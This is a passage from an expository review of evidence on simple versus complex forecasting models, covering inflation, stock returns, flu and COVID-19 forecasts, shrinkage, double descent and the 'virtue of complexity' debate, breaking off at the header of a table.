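Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, compared the two periods using the price index for national output. Their data began in 1960, and their forecasts ran from 1970 to 2004. Each forecast used only data up to its date, though not always the figures first published. The table gives the mean squared error of forecasts four quarters ahead, relative to that of an autoregression that uses past inflation alone.

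| Forecast | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's inflation | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| One-parameter trend model, ten years of data | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Trend model published in 1977, never re-estimated | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Autoregression plus unemployment | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Autoregression plus capacity utilisation | 0.79 | 1.35 |

In absolute terms, inflation had become much easier to forecast. The autoregression's root mean squared error fell from 1.89 percentage points to 0.62. But adding measures of economic activity, which had improved the forecasts before 1984, now made them considerably worse.

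In the one-parameter trend model, inflation is a slowly wandering trend plus temporary noise. Its forecasts are the same as those of exponential smoothing, where α is the weight on the latest quarter. Before 1984 the trend moved a lot, and the estimated α was about 0.72. After 1984 the typical shock to the trend fell from 0.91 to 0.26 percentage points, while the temporary noise barely changed. The estimated α dropped to 0.34, giving the last four quarters weights of 0.34, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10.

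Atkeson and Ohanian's benchmark gives each of those quarters a similar weight, 0.25. It worked well after 1984 because it happened to be close to the best simple smoothing method for those years. It did much worse before 1984, particularly at short horizons. Its squared error one quarter ahead was almost twice the autoregression's.

The 1977 model in the table, by Charles Nelson and William Schwert, has a single smoothing parameter, which they estimated from monthly data for 1953 to 1971. Stock and Watson tested it on four price indexes at four horizons, and it produced the best forecasts for 1984 to 2004 in 11 of the 16 cases. The old parameter did well because the inflation trend had become about as stable as it was in the 1950s and 1960s. The model would be a risky choice today for anyone unsure that the trend would stay stable.

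Stock and Watson's results also help to separate weak information from estimation error. Past inflation explains part of the quarterly change in inflation, and they measured how much of the rest unemployment could explain. For the version of unemployment that a forecaster could have calculated at the time, this share fell from 10.3 percent before 1984 to 3.8 percent afterwards. The regression has five unemployment coefficients, and five useless predictors would explain about 6 percent of the variation over 84 quarters by chance. This measure therefore shows no clear sign that unemployment carried useful information after 1984.

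Unemployment looks more useful in hindsight. When Stock and Watson used later data to estimate its normal level, it explained 11.8 percent of the remaining change after 1984. Forecasts based on unemployment may therefore have failed partly because forecasters didn't know at the time whether it was unusually high or low.

Weak information and estimation error don't fully explain the results. Five useless coefficients estimated from 96 to 180 quarters should add about 3 to 6 percent to the squared error. Overlap between successive one-year forecasts could make the increase up to about four times as large, but the actual increase was 48 percent. The coefficients probably also reflected a relationship from the 1970s that had since changed.

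These comparisons are less precise than they look. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken found that much of the Phillips curve's apparent decline in accuracy could be due to chance. One likely reason, given in Stock and Watson's survey, is that the years 1990 to 2003 contain only 14 separate one-year periods. The results also depend on the benchmark. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* uses as its benchmark an unusual autoregression in which inflation can also depend on its own future values. Against that benchmark, the Phillips curve's relative accuracy changed little.

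### Survey forecasts and good starting values

Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright (2013) compared a wide range of methods in a handbook chapter on forecasting inflation, and found that surveys of professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's forecasts did best. Much of their advantage came from starting with a better estimate of inflation in the current quarter. Official figures for the quarter appear late, but a person who follows petrol prices and monthly reports already knows a good deal about what they will show. Statistical models improved when Faust and Wright gave them the same starting estimate.

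Faust and Wright built a simple benchmark that starts at the survey estimate of current inflation and moves smoothly towards the long-run survey forecast. Suppose current inflation is 4 percent, the long-run forecast is 2 percent, and half of the gap closes each quarter. The forecasts for the next three quarters are then 3, 2.5 and 2.25 percent. Faust and Wright fixed the speed in advance, so they didn't have to re-estimate anything, and few of the larger models forecast inflation more accurately.

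Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei had reported similar results in 2007, according to Stock and Watson's literature review. Between 1985 and 2002, survey forecasts nearly always beat the best model based on past inflation alone, for the measures of inflation that the surveys covered. Ang, Bekaert and Wei suggested that people may notice a change in the economy before it affects a regression's forecasts. If so, inflation was more predictable than the failure of the Phillips curve suggests, but the regressions lacked some of the useful information or adjusted to it too slowly.

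### Can larger models forecast inflation better?

A factor model lets forecasters use many predictors without estimating a coefficient for each. It summarises dozens of related series in one or a few indexes, and the forecasting regression uses only those indexes. In 1999 Stock and Watson summarised 85 measures of economic activity this way and improved on an autoregression both before and after 1984. Their 2008 survey also describes a study by William Gavin and Kevin Kliesen in which factor forecasts for 1983 to 2007 had root mean squared errors 5 to 12 percent lower than those of simple benchmarks.

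Sandra Eickmeier and Christina Ziegler reviewed 46 studies of factor forecasts for output and inflation and concluded that these forecasts tend to beat those of small models. But the evidence for the United States is mixed, because Atkeson and Ohanian's benchmark beat a Phillips curve with a published factor index between 1984 and 1999. A factor model is large in the amount of data it uses, but its final regression can have as few coefficients as a small model.

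The strongest evidence for a flexible model comes from Marcelo Medeiros and three co-authors (2021). They forecast US inflation each month from 1990 to 2015, using about 500 candidate predictors built from current and recent values of 122 economic series. A random forest was the most accurate method overall. It beat forecasts that repeated past inflation, an autoregression, and Stock and Watson's trend model, with mean squared errors up to about 30 percent lower.

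A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, and each split in a tree can use only a random selection of the predictors. A single tree has high variance, but the trees' errors are partly different, so averaging cancels much of that variance. A forest can therefore be very flexible without having the estimation error of an ordinary regression with 500 predictors.

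Medeiros and co-authors gave many methods the same predictors, so they could check whether some methods lost information in estimation. They also tested combinations of forests and linear methods. In one test, a forest chose the predictors and a linear regression made the forecast. In another, a linear method chose the predictors and a forest made the forecast. Neither combination matched the full forest, which suggests that both its way of choosing predictors and its ability to capture curved relationships mattered. So at least from 1990 to 2015, the large set of predictors contained useful information that simpler methods missed.

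Andrea Naghi and two co-authors reproduced the main American results in 2024. Whether the gain lasts is less certain, because the original test ended before prices surged in 2021 and 2022. Each forecast from a forest is an average of past outcomes, so it can't exceed the highest inflation in its training data. More importantly, the forest can only use relationships that held in the past, and Stock and Watson's results for unemployment show how much those relationships can change.

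### Share returns

Forecasters of the stock market usually try to predict the equity premium, the return on shares minus the return on safe government bills. The benchmark is the average premium so far. They often report an out-of-sample R²,

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ historical average's mean squared error)

which is positive if the model beats the average and negative if it does worse.

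Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch (2008) tested the predictors economists had proposed for stock returns, such as dividend yields, interest rates and inflation, with some data going back to the nineteenth century. Most did worse than the historical average return out of sample, and many no longer fitted well even in sample. A regression with all the predictors at once, which they called the "kitchen sink", fitted the past best but forecast very badly.

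The formula for estimation error shows why. Suppose the true R² for monthly returns is 0.5 percent. If it all comes from one predictor, the forecaster needs about 200 months of data before including that predictor improves the forecast. If it is spread over fifteen independent predictors, including them all helps only after about 3,000 months, or 250 years. The dividend yield also changes slowly from month to month, so a forecaster using even that one predictor may need much more than 200 months.

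John Campbell and Samuel Thompson (2008) replied that many of the predictors beat the historical average once simple restrictions are imposed. Theory suggests, for example, that a high dividend yield should predict high returns. If the estimated coefficient has the wrong sign, their method sets it to zero. It also sets a negative forecast premium to zero, because investors would be unlikely to hold shares if they expected to earn less than on safe bills. Other versions took the coefficients from theory, which avoided most of the estimation, and these forecast better still.

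This is good evidence that estimation was hiding some information, because Campbell and Thompson changed only how the models used the predictors. A later study by David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou (2010) supports the same conclusion. A regression on all their predictors together forecast poorly, but a simple average of forecasts from models with one predictor each beat the historical average.

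The gains were small, but even a small R² can matter to an investor. For one who can adjust the amount in shares every month and cares only about average return and variance, using the forecast multiplies the average return above the safe rate by

(S² + R²) / (S² × (1 − R²))

where S is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the stock market. With S at 0.12, an R² of 0.5 percent raises that return by about 35 percent. This calculation ignores trading costs and assumes that the forecaster's advantage will continue.

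Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov later extended the test to the end of 2021 and added 29 predictors that researchers had proposed since the first study. More than a third of the new predictors were no longer statistically significant even in sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. Restricting coefficients can't help a predictor that only looked useful by chance, and some of these may have been published because they were the best of many that researchers had tried. A few predictors still performed reasonably well. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argue that return models should be far larger, with more parameters than observations.

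## Why do simple rules hold up when conditions change?

Estimation error makes large models less accurate even when the process behind the data stays the same. When that process changes, as it does in economies, markets and epidemics, even a precisely estimated model can fail. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) argue that the main cause of systematic forecast failure is location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average level around which a series moves. A new law, technology or competitor can cause such a shift.

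Clements and Hendry list seven sources of forecast error and ask whether the effects of each average out to zero. The effects of estimation error and noise mostly do, since they make some forecasts too high and others too low. But a location shift makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. A change in a predictor's coefficient usually does less damage. If the effect of temperature on a shop's sales halves, the forecasts will be too high in hot months and too low in cold ones, and the errors will roughly cancel over a year.

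### When the average jumps

Suppose a shop's monthly sales are a fixed average plus independent noise with variance s², and the average then jumps by d. A model that always forecasts exactly the old average has an expected squared error of s² before the jump and s² + d² after it.

The naive forecast repeats last month's sales, which contain noise of their own. Its error combines two months of noise, so the expected squared error is 2s². In the month of the jump it also misses by d, but a month later it starts from the new level and the error returns to 2s². After a jump the naive forecast is therefore better if

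2s² < s² + d²

that is, if the jump is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. As long as nothing changes, its squared error is twice the model's.

Say the noise has a standard deviation of 4 units and average sales fall from 130 to 118. The table gives the expected squared errors and adds exponential smoothing with α = 0.3.

| Month | Old average | Exponential smoothing | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
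| Before the fall | 16 | 18.8 | 32 |
| Month of the fall | 160 | 162.8 | 176 |
| One month later | 160 | 89.4 | 32 |
| Two months later | 160 | 53.4 | 32 |
| Four months later | 160 | 27.1 | 32 |

Exponential smoothing is a compromise that adds little error when conditions are stable. After the fall, it closes 30 percent of the remaining gap between its forecast and the new level each month, so by the fourth month it is again more accurate than the naive forecast.

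Whether the naive forecast is more accurate in the long run depends on how often the average shifts and how quickly someone corrects the model. Compared with the model, the naive forecast has an expected squared error that is 16 higher in every quiet month and 128 lower in every month that the old average stays in use after the fall. Three such months offset two quiet years. Re-estimating the average from all the data corrects the model slowly. With 60 months of old data, the estimate moves only a sixth of the way to the new average in a year, which leaves it 10 units too high.

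Parameter count doesn't explain these results. The model whose forecasts keep missing has only one parameter, the average. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, uses it as an example of a simple model that is generally useless for forecasting the level of a series.

### Models that return to an old average

Few economists would forecast with a fixed average, but in many of their models a series moves part of the way back towards a long-run average, or towards a stable relationship with other series. Econometricians call these equilibrium-correction models. In *Seeing into the Future* (2019), Castle and Hendry include in this class almost all time-series regressions and autoregressions, as well as the large theoretical models of whole economies.

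Suppose sales close half of any gap from their average each month, and the model uses this correct rate. The average falls from 130 to 118 without the forecaster knowing. Ignoring noise, sales go from 130 to 124, then 121, then 119.5. The model still uses 130 as the average, so it forecasts a rise to 127 when sales are at 124, and to 125.5 when they are at 121. Every forecast is 6 units too high, and these two predict a recovery while sales are still falling.

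Castle and Hendry show the same pattern in forecasts of American output up to eight quarters ahead around the 2008 recession. When plotted together, the forecasts stick up from the falling line of actual output like a hedgehog's spines. The errors stayed large until output was close to its lowest point.

The naive forecast is too high by 6 units in the first month, 3 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Clements and Hendry explain that this crude rule recovers because the latest observation comes from the real process, so it already reflects the new average, any coefficients that have changed and any variables the forecaster has left out. For series with a trend, such as output, they analyse a version that repeats the latest change instead of the latest value.

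### How to make a large model adapt

Hendry (2005) proposed a remedy that keeps the model and removes its attachment to the old average. The forecaster takes the model's equation and subtracts the same equation one period earlier. For the shop, the two equations are

this month's change = ½ × (average − last month's sales)

last month's change = ½ × (average − sales two months ago)

The average cancels out in the subtraction, which leaves the simple rule that this month's change is half of last month's. After a fall from 130 to 124, the rule forecasts a fall of 3 units, to 121, which is correct.

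An older remedy, intercept correction, adjusts the next forecast by the model's latest error. The model was 6 units too high in the first month, so the forecaster lowers the next forecast from 127 to 121. In this example the two remedies always give the same number.

| Month | Actual sales | Uncorrected model | Naive | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month of the fall | 124 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
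| One month later | 121 | 127 | 124 | 121 |
| Two months later | 119.5 | 125.5 | 121 | 119.5 |
| Squared error in quiet times, relative to the uncorrected model | – | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |

As the last row shows, correcting fully for the latest error doubles the squared error when nothing has changed, because the latest error contains a month of noise as well as any shift. Adding the average of the last four errors instead raises the squared error by only 25 percent, but it takes four months to correct fully for a shift.

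The correction adds no coefficients to the model, and it also works for a regression with twenty predictors. The ability to adapt protects a forecast after a shift, and a large model can have that ability too. Castle makes this argument against treating simplicity as the cause, and cites Smyl's winning M4 entry as a highly complex model that forecast well. That entry used exponential smoothing, which kept its estimate of each series' level close to the recent data.

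Model size still matters in one way, because a forecaster who searches many predictors may keep one that has no real effect. If that predictor's average later shifts, the forecasts shift too, even though the series being forecast does not. Castle and Hendry describe this as the main difficulty in choosing a forecasting model by testing many variables, although re-estimating the model soon shrinks that predictor's coefficient.

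They also compare two methods of forecasting British output one step ahead from 2008 to 2012. The adaptive method had a much smaller bias and squared error than the conventional one, though the period favours it because it begins with a deep recession. In simulations, an average of an econometric model, an adaptive method and a small autoregression often came close to the lowest error, so averaging suits a forecaster who can't tell whether a shift is coming. No method helps with a shift that happens after the forecast is made.

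Some of the economic results fit this account, such as the poor inflation forecasts that unemployment-based models made after 1984. Location shifts explain the exchange-rate models' failures less convincingly, because those models did badly over many periods.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them in a linear model trained on data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on the following year, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But correlation doesn't measure bias, so estimates that are always 10 points too high can still correlate perfectly with the true values.

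When swine flu spread in the summer of 2009, Google Flu Trends underestimated it. The model had learned from years in which flu came in winter. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50 percent. Google revised the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

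Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates with a rule that predicts this week's share of visits will equal the latest share the CDC has published. They used every week with a Google estimate, from March 2007 to August 2015. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points, first against the CDC's final figures and then with the figures as first published, which are missing for some weeks.

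| Method | Final figures | First-published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Latest published share | 0.20 | 0.27 |

A regression on the latest share, with two parameters re-estimated every week, did about as well as the rule on the final figures. It did slightly better on the first-published figures, with an error of 0.24. Another rule with no parameters, which repeats the figure from a year earlier, had an error of 0.73 because flu seasons differ so much. The successful rule was therefore accurate because it used recent data, not just because it had no parameters to estimate.

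Errors in the same direction for two years suggest that the link between searches and illness had shifted. Katsikopoulos and colleagues mention one possible reason, that news reports about flu led healthy people to search out of curiosity. Subtracting the average error of recent weeks would probably have removed much of the bias.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the rule used the CDC's latest figure while Google's original model used only searches. Search data can also be useful. Castle cites work by Jurgen Doornik in which searches for terms such as "cough" and "high fever" helped predict flu-related visits.

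Overfitting may also have contributed. Castle argues that strict statistical tests can prevent it. With 10,000 useless candidate predictors and a significance level of 0.0001, only one passes on average. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, object that cutting 50 million search terms to 45 didn't stop Google's model from failing. At Castle's significance level, about 5,000 of 50 million useless candidates would still pass, so the test would have to be far stricter. Even a stricter test would only guard against chance relationships, and real relationships can also change.

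The reply also tests whether following trends improves the rule. Adding 44 percent of the latest weekly change, a share estimated from 2004–2007 data, reduced the mean absolute error only slightly.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts began collecting weekly forecasts from many research teams for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, as in the M competitions. The Hub's baseline predicted that the latest weekly count would continue, with a range based on the size of past weekly changes.

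In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 models and a baseline on 79 weeks of deaths in the 50 states. They used the weighted interval score, which penalises forecasts for wide ranges and for outcomes outside them, so lower scores are better. Overall, 18 of the 27 models beat the baseline.

Only 11 models beat the baseline when forecasting one week ahead, but 19 did four weeks ahead. Deaths usually change little in a week, so the latest count is hard to improve on. An epidemic can grow or shrink a great deal over four weeks, and the baseline's average score rose from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four.

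The most accurate forecast was the Hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible submissions. Its score was 39 percent below the baseline's, and it beat the baseline in every state. The best individual model scored 37 percent below the baseline. The baseline did worst when a state reported a backlog of old deaths in a single week. A rule that follows the latest value adapts quickly to a real shift, but it also projects a one-week outlier forward as if it were a lasting change.

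Forecasts of cases were much less successful. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did so for the country as a whole. Most models of deaths could use case counts as an early signal, since people test positive before they die, but forecasters of cases had no comparable signal.

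Forecasts were also overconfident when conditions changed. As cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside ranges that should have contained 95 percent of them. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. The baseline always predicts no change, yet it beat most teams even while cases were rising or falling. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider ranges. Its success with cases is therefore partly evidence for using wider ranges, and weaker evidence that the latest value was the best single guess.

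More recent evaluations show that large models can do well if they are updated as new data arrive. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and improve programs that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, the system chose a new program based on accuracy over the preceding six weeks. Its average score was 26, compared with 29 for the Hub's ensemble. The test was retrospective and used data as they stood in May 2025, whereas the Hub's teams had to forecast live. Classic autoregressive models were still among the best individual entries in the Hub.

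New variants also caused problems for other forecasters. Bowie and Friston (2025), in *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology*, checked a detailed epidemic model's projections for Britain three, six and twelve months ahead. The projections could be within 10 percent of the outcome, but only in certain phases, such as before highly transmissible variants appeared. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the Australian ensemble performed worst during the first Omicron wave.

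### Turning points

A rule that follows the latest value adapts after a change but can't predict one. Castle points out that such a rule can't forecast an epidemic while it grows exponentially. Adding a trend helps during growth but makes the forecasts overshoot at the peak.

Suppose each infected person would infect two others if everyone were susceptible, and nobody can catch the disease twice. New infections in each round are then

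2 × infections in the last round × share of people still susceptible

If 1 percent of the population is infected at the start, the later rounds look like this, in percent of the population:

| Round | New infections | Latest value | Latest growth rate repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 21.2 |
| 6 | 20.2 | 18.2 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 20.2 | 22.4 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 14.3 | 10.1 |

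Repeating the latest value gives a forecast that is too low while infections rise and too high while they fall. Repeating the growth rate is more accurate in rounds 4 and 5, but it predicts another rise in round 7, when infections fall by almost a third. The epidemic turns because it runs out of susceptible people, which neither rule takes into account. More data would not help, because the error is bias rather than variance.

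The equation predicts every round correctly, and it is also a small model. The forecaster needs only the number of people each person infects and the share still susceptible. But both are hard to estimate during a real epidemic. Katsikopoulos and colleagues note that nobody observes the true number of infections, and that even perfect data can't uniquely determine the parameters of the standard epidemic models. People also change their behaviour. Most models in the Hub, including models with equations for transmission, predicted too few deaths as waves rose and too many as they fell.

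Data from elsewhere can sometimes give earlier warning. *Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring* tested epidemic models on ten years of flu-like illness in Europe, using the latest value as the benchmark forecast. Models that linked regions forecast consistently better than models of each region alone, and were useful around the start and peak of a wave.

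## Can a model with more parameters than observations forecast well?

When a regression has more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. A forecaster can pick one of those sets by some rule, or accept a worse fit to get smaller coefficients. Either way, the number of coefficients becomes a poor measure of how much the forecasts would vary from one sample to another.

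### Ridge regression and the effective number of parameters

Ridge regression, a standard form of shrinkage, chooses the coefficients that minimise

sum of squared errors on the past data + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + … + bₖ²)

The forecaster sets the penalty λ, often by trying several values on held-back data. A λ of zero gives least squares. A very large λ pushes all the slopes almost to zero. Forecasters normally don't penalise the constant, so the forecast is then close to the past average.

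The twenty weak predictors did not improve least-squares forecasts with fewer than 123 observations. Each contributes 0.01 to the variance of the series, and the noise variance is 1. Suppose there are 60 observations and the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample. Each least-squares coefficient then has a variance of 1/60, or about 0.017, which is more than the 0.01 its predictor contributes. Ridge regression multiplies each of these estimates by T/(T + λ), where T is the number of observations and λ is the size of the penalty. The best λ is the noise variance divided by the variance one predictor contributes, or 100, which makes the multiplier 60/160 = 0.375.

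Dropping all twenty predictors adds 0.2 to the squared error, and including them at full weight adds 0.333. Multiplying their estimated weights by 0.375 adds only 0.125. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the best multiplier, λ, and errors in that estimate lose some of this gain.

Each shrunken coefficient follows the data 0.375 times as closely as an unrestricted one, so the twenty together count as 7.5 effective parameters. The general formula is

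effective parameters = sum of dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ)

where the dⱼ measure how much the predictors vary in each of k uncorrelated directions. It is the measure that Tibshirani used for the cost of searching, applied to shrinkage. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compare a model with 1,000 predictors and an enormous penalty to one with 15 predictors and no penalty. The first has one effective parameter, its constant, and the second has 16.

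### The Minnesota prior

Many economic series are close to random walks, so a forecaster with little data should start from a coefficient of 1, rather than 0, on a series' own latest value. Robert Litterman and other economists in Minnesota built this idea into vector autoregressions around 1980. Their Minnesota prior pulls the coefficient on each series' own latest value towards 1 and all the others towards 0. Without any data, the system would be a set of separate random walks.

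The prior also sets how strongly to pull each coefficient toward its default value. The pull is usually stronger for coefficients on older values and on other series. Suppose the prior's standard deviation is 0.2 for the coefficient on a series' own latest value and 0.05 for the coefficient on its value four periods ago. The data alone give estimates of 0.7 and 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. Treating each coefficient separately and weighting by precision, the forecaster gets 0.85 and 0.02. Chen and Wang point out that the performance of such systems depends on both the default values and the strength of the pull.

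Marta Bańbura, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin tested how large such a system can usefully be in *Large Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (2010). Their largest system used 13 lags of 131 monthly American series, so each equation had 1,703 lag coefficients, far more than the number of months in the data. They increased the shrinkage as they added series, to stop the larger systems from fitting the past too closely. With this adjustment, the largest system forecast employment, prices and the central bank's interest rate better than small systems. A system of about twenty series achieved most of the improvement.

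This result is good evidence that a very large model can forecast well from limited data. But the model starts from the naive forecast and departs from it only where the data provide enough evidence, so it has much in common with a small model despite its 1,703 coefficients.

### A few predictors or many weak ones?

Ridge regression keeps every predictor and suits a dense signal, which comes from many predictors with small effects. The lasso penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, so it suits a sparse signal, which comes from a few predictors.

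In *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2021), Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri tested whether the signal in economic data is sparse, with only a few predictors that matter, or dense, with many. Their model estimates both the probability that a predictor matters and how strongly to shrink the ones that do. Estimating both is important because a method without shrinkage has to drop predictors to limit its variance, so its results look sparse even when the signal is dense. They applied the model to six datasets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. The data clearly favoured a small set of predictors in only one case. In the others, many combinations were plausible, often with a large number of predictors.

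So a short list of selected variables is weak evidence that only those variables matter. It also doesn't prove that the signal is dense, since there was often too little data to tell. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) cites work by Shen and Xiu in which dense methods tended to forecast better when signals were weak, even if the true signal was sparse. When signals are that weak, a method that selects predictors often picks the wrong ones.

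*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) reports a contrasting result. It compares two methods of building a portfolio from a very large set of candidate factors. Both methods fit the past data exactly, but the sparse portfolio had the higher Sharpe ratio only when there were very many candidates for each observation.

### Double descent

A forecaster can also use more predictors than observations without an explicit penalty. The usual rule is to choose, from all the sets of coefficients that fit the past perfectly, the one with the smallest sum of squares. Ridge regression approaches this smallest-norm fit as λ falls to zero.

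The smallest-norm rule shrinks forecasts toward the average by itself. Suppose the only past month had a return 2 points above average, and each of k predictors equals +1 or −1. The smallest-norm fit gives every predictor a coefficient of size 2/k, with signs chosen so the contributions add up to 2. In a new month with unrelated signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and a typical forecast is about 2/√k points from the average. That is 0.2 points with 100 predictors and 0.02 with 10,000.

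For independent, equally scaled predictors and a noise variance of 1, Trevor Hastie and three colleagues published the large-sample error in 2022. Let g be the number of predictors per observation and r² the total signal. When g is above 1, the smallest-norm fit adds

r² × (1 − 1/g) + 1/(g − 1)

to the unavoidable error. The first term is squared bias. T observations provide information about the coefficients in only T of k directions, so the fit misses a share 1 − 1/g of the signal. The second term is variance, which is enormous when g is just above 1 and shrinks as g grows.

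The table uses a total signal of 0.2, spread evenly over all the predictors. When g is below 1, the second column shows ordinary least squares. The last column shows ridge regression with the best possible penalty, from the same theory.

| Predictors per observation | Added error, no penalty | Added error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.148 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0.168 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.184 |
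| 10 | 0.29 | 0.197 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.200 |

Without a penalty, the error peaks where the predictors are as numerous as the observations and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. It looks like a triumph for large models, but ignoring every predictor adds only 0.2, which is less than any figure in the second column. Subtracting r² from the formula shows that the smallest-norm fit beats ignoring the predictors only if

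r² > g/(g − 1)

The right-hand side is always above 1, so the signal has to be larger than the noise. For monthly share returns, the signal is perhaps a hundredth of the noise or less. The best ridge penalty removes the peak and always does at least slightly better than 0.2, though the gain is tiny with ten predictors per observation.

Equally scaled predictors are an unfavourable case. If the predictors vary a lot in the few directions that carry the signal, and only a little in the many others, a model can fit the noise in those other directions without much harm to its forecasts. This is called benign overfitting, and it helps explain why some very large models predict well in fields with strong signals.

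Guo and colleagues also found double descent in forecasts of the American stock market. They fitted models to 12, 60 or 120 months of returns, and each time the error peaked when there were as many features as observations. The error fell as they added more features, but stayed higher than that of a forecast equal to the average return over the same months.

### The "virtue of complexity"

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue for using very large models to predict returns. In their slides, they advise forecasters to use as many features as they can compute.

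"The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction" judges a model mainly by the profits of a timing strategy, in which an investor holds shares in proportion to the forecast. It assumes that the true relationship is too complicated for any small model and that each feature is expected to contribute equally to a fixed total signal, so adding features brings the model closer to the truth. It proves that the strategy's expected return rises with the number of features and that, with suitable shrinkage, its Sharpe ratio does too.

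An example shows how this is consistent with the errors in the last table. Suppose the true model has ten equally important features per observation, with a total signal of 0.2, and the investor fits a model to only some of them, without a penalty.

| Features used per observation | Added squared error | Monthly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 0.005 |
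| 2 | 1.34 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.050 |

The largest model has by far the best Sharpe ratio, yet its squared error is still higher than the 0.2 from always forecasting the average. A timing strategy makes money if high forecasts tend to come before high returns. Doubling every forecast doesn't change the strategy's Sharpe ratio, but forecasts that are too large increase squared error. Multiplying the largest model's forecasts by about 0.15 would reduce its added error to 0.197.

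So the theorem is compatible with poor forecasts in the usual sense. It also depends heavily on how the signal is spread across the features. If the investor could put the most useful features first, a small model might capture most of the signal. The example with twenty weak predictors showed that a small model can be preferable even when it is misspecified, contrary to the statement in Kelly and colleagues' slides that a "small model is preferable only if it is correctly specified".

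For their test on real data, Kelly and colleagues forecast the monthly return on the American stock market from 1926 to 2020. They started with 14 predictors that Goyal and Welch had tested and added last month's return as a fifteenth. To create a feature, they multiplied the predictors by random weights, added up the results and took the sine or cosine of the total. Repeating this with new weights gave them up to 12,000 features. They fitted the coefficients to only the latest 12 months, so the largest model had 1,000 features per observation.

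The strategy's volatility spiked at about 12 features and fell again with more, as the theory predicts. Strategies using the largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and their return not explained by market exposure had a t-statistic of 2.9. They almost never bet on a fall, and they cut their holdings to nearly zero before 14 of 15 recessions.

The same slides state that the Sharpe ratio "nearly doubles" relative to buying and holding shares, but the figures in Guo and colleagues don't support this. Holding the market from 1931 to 2020 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, higher than that of the timing strategy alone. The strategy could still have been worth adding to a holding of shares, which the t-statistic of 2.9 measures.

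### What did the model learn from twelve months?

Twelve months is very little data for predictors that move as slowly as the dividend yield. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the large model learned nothing useful about the predictors from its 12 months. The argument has four steps:

1. With more features than observations, the smallest-norm forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training data. The weights depend on how similar today's predictors are to those of each past month.
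2. With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is approximately exp(−2 × squared distance between their original predictors). A squared distance of 0.25 gives 0.61, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.14.
3. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the latest months are the most similar to today and their returns get the largest weights. The model therefore buys after recent gains, which investors call momentum.
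4. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months look different from today, so all the weights shrink and the model holds fewer shares.

The result is momentum trading that takes smaller positions in volatile times. Nagel imitated it with a rule that needs no regression. The rule weights the last 12 returns in the proportions 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, then divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors.

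Nagel then ran the model and the simple rule on three versions of the data. In the second, artificial noise made returns tend to reverse, so momentum lost money. In the third, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to the predictors, which destroyed most of their information about returns but kept their persistence and volatility. The table gives t-statistics for the returns that market exposure doesn't explain. The last column also adjusts for exposure to the simple rule.

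| Data | Large model | Simple rule | Large model, allowing for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
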